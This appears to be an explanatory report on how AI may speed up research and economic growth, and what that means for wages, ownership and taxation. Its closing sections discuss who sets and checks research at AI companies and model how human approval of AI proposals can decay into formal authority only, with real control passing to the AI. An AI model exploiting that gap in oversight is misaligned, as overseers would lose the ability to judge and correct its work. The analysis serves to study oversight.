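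More progress on software or mathematics tests won't settle the disagreement, because even with unlimited cognitive output, growth could be slow if σ is low. Measuring the automation rate again would be a more direct test. If people did 19% of tasks in 2023, then by 2033 they would do about 16% at an automation rate of 1.7% a year, about 13% at 4%, and about 3% at 18%. ChatGPT's estimates are probably too rough to distinguish the first two rates, but a fall to 3% would be easy to detect.

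Particular jobs could show sooner whether automation will continue at its historical rate. Jones and Tonetti list work that seems likely to stay human for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of those jobs that growth requires. If electrical firms are using robots by then to rewire old buildings because they cost less than electricians, the historical rate will no longer be a good guide. If firms still hire electricians for nearly all of that work, one of the clearest predictions in the optimists' timetable will have been wrong.

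The share of national income that goes to computing is another indicator. If AI gets cheaper but keeps doing much the same tasks, this share should fall, as it did after 2000. If it keeps rising while AI gets cheaper, machines are probably taking over new tasks fast enough to outweigh the falling cost of the old ones. A few years of data would not be enough to tell, because the share also rose during the dot-com boom.

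## What AI has done so far to science and industrial research

The growth models depend on how much AI raises research output. Researchers outside the AI companies have looked for that effect in papers, citations, protein structures, mathematical proofs and drug experiments. These measure different things. A language model can help a scientist write more papers without improving them, a good paper may contain no discovery, and a discovery may take decades to become a product. So far the evidence is strongest for a rise in the number of papers and weakest for useful products.

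### More papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. To detect language model use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, noted how the wording changed, and looked for the same changes in later abstracts. They counted an author as a user from the first paper that showed these changes. Compared with similar authors who had no such paper, users' output rose by 36% in an archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% in one for biology and 60% in one for the social sciences.

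The gains were largest for scholars who probably find it harder to write in English. Those with Asian names at Asian institutions produced 43% to 89% more, depending on the archive, while those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries produced 24% to 46% more. This suggests that much of the gain came from faster writing.

Some of this increase in output may not come from AI. A scientist who has just finished several projects has more abstracts in which language model use could be detected, so a productive spell can look like the result of adopting a model. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Their data also end in June 2024, before models that can reason through long problems became available, so the effect today could be quite different.

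*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about AI as a research tool, such as a neural network that classifies images of cells. It identifies about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive almost five times as many citations.

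AI probably doesn't cause a gap that large. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories are more likely to try new methods, and they would publish more even without AI. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persists among scientists with similar early careers, but this comparison can't remove every difference between them.

A study with a narrower comparison found a far smaller effect. *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) compared researchers who built on AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, with other structural biologists whose earlier careers had been similar. Building on AlphaFold2 was associated with 2.5% more papers for individual researchers and 5.1% more for laboratories.

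### Quality and breadth

Kusumegi and colleagues also asked whether good writing still indicates good research. Among papers written without AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The result doesn't establish that AI-assisted papers are worse on average, because it compares AI-assisted papers only with one another. But editors can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of care, and they have more papers to judge.

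Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers building on AlphaFold2 received 25% to 30% more citations than ordinary work in structural biology. But papers building on other recent advances in the field, including some that involved no AI, had a similar advantage. Much of the advantage probably comes from following a breakthrough of any kind.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a language model to place papers on a map, with similar subjects close together, and calculated how much of the map a random batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.6% less than batches of other papers. AI papers clustered where data were plentiful, and the papers that cited them engaged less with one another.

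The 4.6% figure is a difference between AI papers and other papers. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything like 4.6%. The clustering would matter more if AI became the normal way to do research, because scientists might then neglect questions that nobody has collected data on.

Language models, by contrast, seem to have broadened what scientists read. Authors who adopted them became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average. The two findings are compatible, since a scientist can read more widely and still choose a topic because the data are available.

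### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold2 offers the best evidence of how AI affects scientific discovery because it automated one well-defined task very quickly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. By 2021, after roughly fifty years of work, biologists had found about 150,000 unique structures. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures for free in July 2021 and more than 200 million in July 2022.

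In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that experiments to determine protein structures did not become rarer after AlphaFold2's release, as they should have if predictions could replace them. Biologists kept depositing structures in the public archive at about the same rate until at least early 2024, and most of the later ones came from experiments begun after the release. Biologists also did not move towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly.

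One reason is that predictions help with the experiments. In the most common method, biologists fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work backwards from the scattered rays to the protein's shape. Working backwards is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. When no similar protein has been solved, AlphaFold2 now supplies a starting shape, and by the end of the study more than half of the X-ray structures of such proteins relied on it. Predictions also leave questions open. A drug designer may need the protein's shape with a drug molecule attached, but AlphaFold2 usually predicts the default shape.

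Other studies find that AlphaFold2 did increase experimental work. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report that researchers who built on it submitted structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compares about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. Structure deposits rose by 41% for a protein with full high-confidence coverage, relative to one with none.

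These increases are relative, so they could have occurred without any rise in the total if biologists switched from some proteins to others. But such a switch should have raised the average prediction quality of the proteins whose structures were determined, and Hill and Stein found almost no change in that average. Mohnen and Gans adjust for the trends that different kinds of protein would have followed anyway, which a simple average does not, and this may explain part of the conflict. The 41% is still weak evidence that structural biology as a whole became more productive.

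The studies also disagree about whether AlphaFold2 led biologists to study less familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans found that the extra work went into proteins with a known structure, where follow-up deposits rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and those that biologists solved tended to resemble known ones. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) tracked about 245,000 structures and found that a long decline in work on novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release, especially in studies that cited it.

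Both could be right, because a decline can end, which is better than its continuing, without any rise in the number of first structures. The two studies also define novelty differently. Mohnen and Gans worry most about the next generation of AI, which will learn from the structures that biologists deposit now. If those structures come mostly from familiar protein families, later systems will have little data on the others.

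The clearest gain appears in research that uses protein structures. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold2 with proteins that already had one, leaving out papers that only reported a structure. Papers about the first group rose by about 23% relative to the second. Interest in the first group had been growing slowly before 2021, but the increase was well above that trend. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives an updated range of 16% to 25%, and more than 35% by 2024.

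One of these papers came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who had spent years trying to learn how zebrafish sperm and egg cells recognise each other. Her team knew that a protein on the egg, called Bouncer, was essential, but not what it attached to. AlphaFold2 predicted the shape of a little-known sperm protein. From this, the team proposed that the sperm protein joins with two others to recognise Bouncer, and their experiments confirmed it.

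### Claimed discoveries in 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so AI can do a larger share of the work there. OpenAI's series of claimed results began in May 2026 with a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results.

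OpenAI released 722 math papers written by an unreleased AI model that attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the findings.

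OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts. A mistaken sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI revised another 14 (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). An OpenAI representative, quoted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, said that the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

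Many of the others come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A successful check makes it very likely that the statement in the code is true, but somebody still has to confirm that the code and the paper express the same thing. For Navier–Stokes, the code apparently doesn't match the written proof, which would mean that the computer hasn't checked the published version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes this finding, by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different ones, so the claim has survived so far.

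Even a correct proof may be hard to use. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation. The proof has a Lean version, but Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly any human seems to have understood it or the other new proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he has known her, found much of the text unclear. Human researchers were also close behind the AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

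OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published proofs of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly computers can solve certain hard problems. Both have Lean versions, and specialists have begun to organise a review of the disproof. The third result concerns the mathematical basis of the Yang–Mills theory in physics. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it, so nobody else can yet confirm or refute the claim.

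Finding proofs has become much easier, and progress is now limited mainly by how quickly people can understand them. If a specialist needed a month to check each of the 722 manuscripts, the October release alone would take 60 years of work. Lean can shorten the checking considerably, but not the time people need to learn the methods and apply them elsewhere.

Few of these results would raise output soon. One manuscript listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) claims a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. When the tables double in width, the method taught in school takes eight times as long, while the new one would take less than five times as long. But record-setting methods of this kind have generally been faster only for tables far larger than anyone uses. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* points out that disproving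 the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't automatically produce a faster program for any practical task either.

In laboratory science, it can be hard to tell who made a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, crediting AI with the whole discovery would count years of human work as a gain from AI.

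### How far the gains have reached in drug development

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from early discovery to the market. The first three to six years go into choosing a target in the body (usually a protein), finding molecules that bind to it, improving the best ones and testing them in animals. Most of the remaining time goes into clinical trials. The AlphaFold studies make it possible to follow one AI advance part of the way along this path:

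| Stage | Effect of AlphaFold2 so far |
|---|---|
| Finding the protein's shape | A free prediction, where an experiment can take months or years |
| Learning what the protein does | About 23% more papers on newly predicted proteins, relative to others |
| Finding molecules that bind to it | No detectable increase for newly predicted proteins |
| Clinical trials and approval | Too early to measure |

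For the third stage, Hill and Stein used a public database of more than 24 million measurements of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. They found no significant rise in tests on newly predicted proteins through 2024. The estimate is imprecise, and the database leaves out most of drug companies' private work, so they could have missed a modest increase.

There are good reasons to expect a delay before extra basic research on proteins leads to more drug research. Over five decades, biologists had already solved the structures of many of the proteins that matter most in disease, so the rest may include fewer good drug targets. Companies also hesitate to target a protein until they know what it does. If this hesitation is the main obstacle, the extra basic research should eventually lead to more drug research.

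Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found somewhat more encouraging signs. Papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, and patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite work that built on it. But researchers who used AlphaFold2 saw no rise in clinical citations to their work as a whole, and patents were just as likely to cite work that built on other recent advances. Clinical citations also don't show that research has led to a treatment. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, calls the impact on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

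Even large gains in the early stages of drug development would shorten the whole process only moderately. Suppose a drug needs 4.5 years of work before trials and 7.5 years for trials and approval. If AI halves the first part, the total falls from 12 years to 9.75. If AI makes the first part instant, the total is still 7.5 years.

AI could do more by choosing candidates more likely to pass the trials, much as the predictor in the earlier drug-search example raised successes per test. If two candidates in ten reached the market instead of one, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials.

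The success rate in trials is therefore the key figure, but measuring it requires many drugs. Researchers would need to follow about 200 AI-chosen candidates and 200 others to the end of trials to distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence. A few early approvals or failures would be weak evidence. Drugs that began with the 2021 predictions would normally enter trials between 2024 and 2027 and reach patients between 2031 and 2036.

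### Industrial laboratories and the cost of research

Companies do much of the research that leads to new products, but there is little good evidence on how AI affects it. For a few months, a study of AI in materials research seemed to provide that evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted it in November 2024. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the *Economist* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered the study, two leading MIT economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service cited it.

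The two economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, later came to doubt the work and alerted MIT. The university announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings. Forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025 that used those findings need to be redone without them.

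In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated the idea production function, which relates research inputs to new ideas, for two tasks in computer vision (teaching computers to interpret images). They found that research there depends more on capital, and less on labour, than traditional R&D does. Similarly, Hao and colleagues found that papers that use AI have 19% fewer authors on average, and that junior scientists account for most of the difference.

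A shift towards capital can speed up growth because societies can add computers faster than they can add scientists. Suppose research capital grows 3% a year and the number of researchers grows 1%, with σ at 1. If capital accounts for 30% of research effort, effort grows 1.6% a year, and if it accounts for 60%, effort grows 2.2%. With the economy-wide r of 0.32, this increase raises long-run technology growth from about 0.5% to 0.7% a year.

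That gain depends on other sciences coming to rely on computing as much as computer vision does. Structural biologists still run about as many experiments as they did before AlphaFold, which suggests a slower shift. The estimate also describes AI research from before the spread of large language models, which have since changed what researchers can automate and how much computing power they use.

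### Why this evidence does not identify an effect on TFP

Most of these studies compare one group of scientists or proteins with another. Suppose biologists write 100 papers a year about solved proteins and 100 about unsolved ones, and AlphaFold2 leads them to move ten papers from solved proteins to unsolved ones. The unsolved proteins now have 110 papers and the solved ones 90, a relative rise of 22%, although the total number of papers hasn't changed. Hill and Stein's 23% could in principle come entirely from such a shift. Their result is good evidence that AI changed what biologists study, but it doesn't measure how much total research output increased.

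Economy-wide statistics include all research, but they're too noisy to reveal a modest effect. If AI made research everywhere 10% more productive, and the results reached the economy at once, American TFP growth would rise from about 1.2% a year to 1.32%. If yearly TFP growth typically varies by one percentage point around its average, economists would need almost 300 years of data to detect the difference reliably. They could detect a doubling of research output within a few years of the new ideas coming into use, but new drugs take a decade or more to reach that point.

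A rise in total factor productivity (TFP) wouldn't prove that AI had improved research, because AI also raises TFP immediately by helping people do ordinary work, such as answering customers and writing software. To separate the two effects, economists would have to compare industries whose research can use AI with similar industries whose research can't, and follow new inventions until they change costs or products. Companies have barely begun to apply most of the discoveries described here.

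## Output, wages and ownership

The effect of automated research on people's incomes depends on how much more the economy produces and how that output is divided between workers and owners. Economists disagree about both, and much of the disagreement is about whether machines will also take over ordinary work.

### Automating production as well as research

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, expect automating production alone to raise growth sharply, because machines would then build more machines. In today's economy, there are soon too few people to operate extra machines. Suppose each machine makes enough in a year to pay for half of a new one, owners reinvest 80% of that, and 10% of machines wear out each year. The number of machines then grows 30% a year without any new ideas. If a better design doubles what each machine makes, growth rises to 70%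 a year and stays there.

Scarce land and energy would slow this growth, but perhaps not by much. In Trammell and Korinek's model with natural resources, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by the share of income that doesn't go to capital. With a fixed population and TFP growing 1.2% a year, output grows 1.8% a year if capital receives a third of income. If machines replaced labour, leaving natural resources as the only scarce input with 5% of income, output would grow 24% a year.

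Automating research alone has a smaller effect in the long run, as the earlier calculation with an r of 0.32 showed, but it could cause a burst of progress first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

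Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that research will not be AI's main contribution. American labour productivity has grown about 1.9% a year since 1988, and they attribute only 0.4 percentage points of that to public and private R&D. About half of the growth came from extra capital per worker. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so replacing ordinary labour would be worth more.

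They also expect research to be hard to automate. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, but for only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI system that could do all 14 tasks could probably do most other jobs too.

The figure of 0.4 points probably understates the role of research, because better technology also makes more investment in capital worthwhile. In the earlier model, 0.4 points of technology growth leads to about 0.67 points of productivity growth when the labour share is 0.6. This raises research's share of the total from about 20% to 35%. Erdil and Barnett accept that the data may miss some benefits of R&D, but reply that even on the estimates by Bloom and colleagues, 1% more research raises output by about 0.3%, half as much as 1%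 more labour.

A response on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, gives reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research early. AI researchers are expensive, few regulations protect their jobs, and the companies have detailed records of their work. A failed experiment matters less than a failed surgery, so unreliable AI can still be useful. The response adds that Erdil and Barnett overlook the feedback loop through chip research.

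Events in 2026 suggest that research is being automated before the wider economy, which is not the order Erdil and Barnett expected. By August, Claude was doing most of the work, under supervision, on about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D tasks. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) found early signs of AI reducing employment in some parts of the wider economy, but no mass automation. Erdil and Barnett could still be right that most of the value will come from automating production rather than research. Trammell and Korinek point out that automated research could speed up the invention of machines that automate everything else. In that case, most of the income would come from production, even though research determined the timing.

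### Wages during the transition

Whether workers gain depends on a simple identity:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is $150,000 and the labour share is 60%, so the average wage is $90,000. If AI halves the labour share to 30% but triples output to $450,000, the average wage rises by half, to $135,000, while capital income per worker rises from $60,000 to $315,000. If output only doubled, the average wage would stay at $90,000. Even when the average wage rises, a few people with scarce skills could receive most of the increase.

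Trammell and Korinek's task model shows how wages can first rise and then fall as automation spreads. The table below applies it to an economy with ten machines per worker and a σ of 0.5, where a person and a machine are equally good at any task machines can do. Output and wages are multiples of what one person would produce without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Average wage | Labour share |
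|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, people move to the tasks that machines cannot yet do, and their work becomes more valuable because those tasks limit output. Later there are too many people for the few tasks left, and wages fall even though output is higher than ever. With 100 machines per worker, wages would peak when machines can do roughly 90% of tasks, at about 30 times the level they would fall to once machines could do the rest. Wages therefore depend on whether automation, which eventually makes labour less scarce, outpaces investment, which makes it scarcer.

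Korinek and Suh (2024) found the same rise and fall in wages when they fitted a similar model to economic data and assumed that machines would take over every task by a fixed date. Trammell and Korinek report that wages in this model end up stagnating at a low level. They consider the initial rise robust but are less sure of the fall, because the value of a person's work once machines can do all of it can't be estimated from today's data.

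### Wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about where wages end up. In his model, AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, which keeps growing. AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy. People may keep some work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts and hospitality.

In Restrepo's model, nobody pays a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. But Restrepo proves that total wages never drop below their level before AI, because if they did, workers would do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to.

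Restrepo's result conflicts with Korinek and Suh's less than it seems to, because he starts from an economy with people but no computing power. In the table, a worker without machines earns 1, the same as after full automation, so the guarantee holds there even though wages end up far below their peak. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee can fail if the zone needs other scarce resources. Today's workers rely on land and equipment, and an AI economy would compete with them for both.

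The two also agree that the path matters. In Restrepo's model, if a shortage of computing power limits the pace of automation, total wages rise smoothly, though workers with a particular skill may lose ground for a while as machines take over some of their tasks. If computing power is plentiful and AI learns tasks one at a time, wages can change suddenly. Workers whose skill is still scarce earn a large premium until AI learns their last task, when their pay drops at once.

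Some jobs may last because customers want a person to do them. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts and religious services (cited in Trammell and Korinek). If people and machines remain imperfect substitutes in this way, and nothing else is scarce, wages can keep rising quickly even as labour's share of income falls towards zero.

### When wages fall

Better machines can reduce wages by drawing investment away from the tools people use. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, investors can put money into robots that work alone or into tools for workers. If capital earns one third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, making robots four times as productive eventually halves wages, because investors buy more robots and fewer tools. Workers' own productivity would have to double to prevent the fall.

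Scarce land or energy can also lower wages, because each worker has less to work with as the workforce grows. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and technology doesn't improve, a 100-fold increase in the combined workforce of people and machines lowers wages by about 21% when 5% of income goes to owners of natural resources, and by 60% when 20% does.

Trammell and Korinek doubt that natural resources will limit growth soon. The share of income going to natural resources is below 5% and not noticeably rising, and humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface. But an economy growing 30% a year would be 100 times as large within 18 years, so a limit that seems remote today could matter within a working lifetime.

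Workers would be worst off if machines could do their jobs for less than a person needs to live on. If a person needs $15,000 a year for food and housing, and a machine can do that person's job for $5,000 a year, no employer has a reason to pay the person enough to survive. Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, and if the cost of living fell below $5,000, people could still live on their wages. The cost of living is less likely to fall that far if machines and people compete for the same land and energy, because food and housing depend heavily on both.

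### Who owns the machines

If most income goes to capital, people's incomes depend mainly on what they own. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel compare the possible results using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest recorded for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

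If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the American income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The actual figure could be higher, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which don't help to build robots or computers. Company shares are more likely to gain, and the Gini for share ownership is above 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

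Inequality could then keep growing. Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that the rich tend to pull ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital lowered returns and raised wages. They think this correction would stop once machines could replace labour. If one family earned 12% a year and another 10%, and both reinvested everything, the first family's wealth relative to the second's would grow about 2.5-fold in 50 years. Large investors can already invest in private companies that most people can't, and these companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000.

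Poor countries might also stop catching up with rich ones. They have grown quickly by giving underused workers better equipment and methods, but having those workers would no longer be much of an advantage if machines could do the work anywhere.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a labour share of zero is an extreme case. It requires either that machines be perfect substitutes for people in everything or that capital keep growing without limit. Capital keeps growing only if its returns stay above what savers demand plus the value that machines lose each year. If savers want 3% and AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, a machine must earn more than 33% of its price a year, however many machines already exist.

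The 30% figure is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the progress that makes old chips less valuable also lets the same savings buy more computing power. Albrecht's broader point is sound, since the capital share could settle at 70% or 80% instead of 100%. Even then, inequality could be far greater than today if ownership stayed as concentrated as it is now.

### Taxes and shared ownership

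Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide because capital can move between countries. If capital earned 5% a year, an investor who sent all new investment abroad would take around a decade to have twice as much there as at home. If it earned 100%, one year would be enough.

Albrecht replies that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers, because people can save less. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, a 50% tax on capital income means that machines must earn 8% before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, and wages fall as long as machines make workers more productive. This is a serious drawback during the transition, when most people still live on wages. The argument applies less to machines that already exist, because their owners can't undo the investment. If labour eventually received almost no income, the main drawback would be slower growth,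 which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

Another proposal is to tax large inheritances, since people seem to care less about money for their heirs than about money they will spend themselves. Taxing land wouldn't reduce its supply, but as long as natural resources receive only 5% of national income, even a 100% tax on that income couldn't raise more than that. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would discourage saving less than a capital tax does, but it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming concentrated, which matters if owning the machines also brings political power.

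Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. A consumer who buys $1 of AI output would pay, say, another 10 cents to the government of the country where they use it, so countries without AI companies would receive some of the revenue. The tax would not apply to AI that businesses use to produce other things. People who run models on their own computers could be hard to tax.

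Other proposals would spread ownership. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns, or paying everyone a universal income. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money so they can earn returns closer to those of the rich. People with no savings would need some capital before pooling could help them.

### What current data show

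Forecasts of AI's effect on output differ greatly. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that firms could profitably automate, a little under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. He relied on early evidence about language models and counted gains in production but not from faster research, so his estimate is a poor guide to what the AI of 2026 could do if firms used it widely.

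Irwin and colleagues cite a 2026 White House report that gives a range of 1% to 45% for AI's effect on world GDP. The report calls the low estimates unlikely because AI investment had already raised American GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. That increase doesn't refute Acemoglu's estimate, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not it later makes anyone more productive.

The economist William Nordhaus (2021) proposed tests for whether the economy is approaching a singularity. Trammell and Korinek summarise the results for four of the main signs, and say that an update to 2025 leads to the same conclusions:

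| Sign of approaching explosive growth | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour across the economy | No, they are still complements |
| Economic growth speeds up | No |
| Information technology makes up a rapidly rising share of capital | No |
| Capital receives a rapidly rising share of income | Only modest increases, which other causes can easily explain |

These results are evidence against an explosion already under way in the wider economy. They are much weaker evidence about the next few years because, as Trammell and Korinek note, an explosion that began with automated research would show few early signs in ordinary economic data.

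## Who sets the questions and checks the answers

Automated research could also change who decides what researchers look for and which results society acts on. Those decisions matter even to people whose incomes are secure, because they help determine which medicines, weapons and AI systems exist. A company can hand most of the work to AI and still make the decisions itself, as AI companies say they do now. To do so in practice, its staff need enough time and knowledge to judge the AI's proposals.

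### Five steps of research

| Step | Who does it at leading AI companies in 2026 | What would change if AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | People, often from ideas that AI helped to produce | Questions that people care about could lose out to ones that score well by AI's criteria |
| Designing a test | People and AI together, and AI alone in some projects | AI would decide what counts as failure |
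| Carrying it out | Mostly AI for writing code, under supervision | Results would arrive faster than people could read them |
| Judging the result | People, with growing help from AI reviewers | People might learn of a mistake only when the result failed in use |
| Deciding what to use | People | A mistake could reach the public before anyone had a chance to object |

OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people "still set our research priorities", judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. It supports this with a breakdown of what its researchers' coding agents write. Every kind of research work grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output.

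That is weak evidence about who sets the direction, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and a 100-word recommendation can commit a team to months of work.

In Anthropic's project on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one, people set the problem and the scoring rules, then AI agents designed every experiment. Larger decisions still seem to depend on people. According to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training Anthropic's models.

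### What it means for AI to lead

Anthropic's index of how much research Claude does uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each one:

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
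| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Does most of the steering and reviews everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | Large pieces, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 (leads) | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects the course and approves the output |
| 5 (autonomous) | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic drew up its own list of 542 tasks and groups of tasks, according to IT之家. Claude led about a quarter of the work in August 2026 and at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. Mint explains that at level 5, an AI system would find a problem, work out a solution, then build, test and deploy it with nobody involved.

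At level 4, Claude "leads" research only in a narrow sense. A project's leader usually has a say in its goal, but Claude starts from someone else's request and needs that person's approval at the end.

But the scale also leaves out how well the supervisor understands the work. Suppose two engineers each approve training code that Claude wrote. One follows every step, while the other sees only that the tests passed. Both tasks are at level 4, although only the first engineer could have spotted a mistake that the tests didn't cover.

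### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal from real authority in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, held by whoever has the relevant information. A manager who approves work she can't assess has only formal authority.

In their model, a manager and a subordinate choose among several projects. Some would be very bad, so neither will pick one blindly. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. If the manager succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average that is better for her than doing nothing.

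Let V be the value to the manager of her own favourite, and c the fraction of that value she gets from the subordinate's favourite. If she becomes informed with probability p and he does with probability q, her expected benefit, before the cost of her effort, is

p · V + (1 − p) · q · c · V

Being informed is therefore worth V · (1 − q·c) to her. Suppose V is 100, c is 0.8 and the subordinate is an AI system that finds a good project half of the time (q = 0.5). Approving its proposals blindly brings her 40 on average, so studying the projects herself is worth another 60. If a better system finds a good project 95% of the time (q = 0.95), blind approval brings her 76 and studying the projects is worth another 24. If studying them takes time she values at 30, she does it with the weaker system and stops with the better one. Real authority then passes to the AI system, although nobody decided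 to transfer it and the manager acted sensibly.

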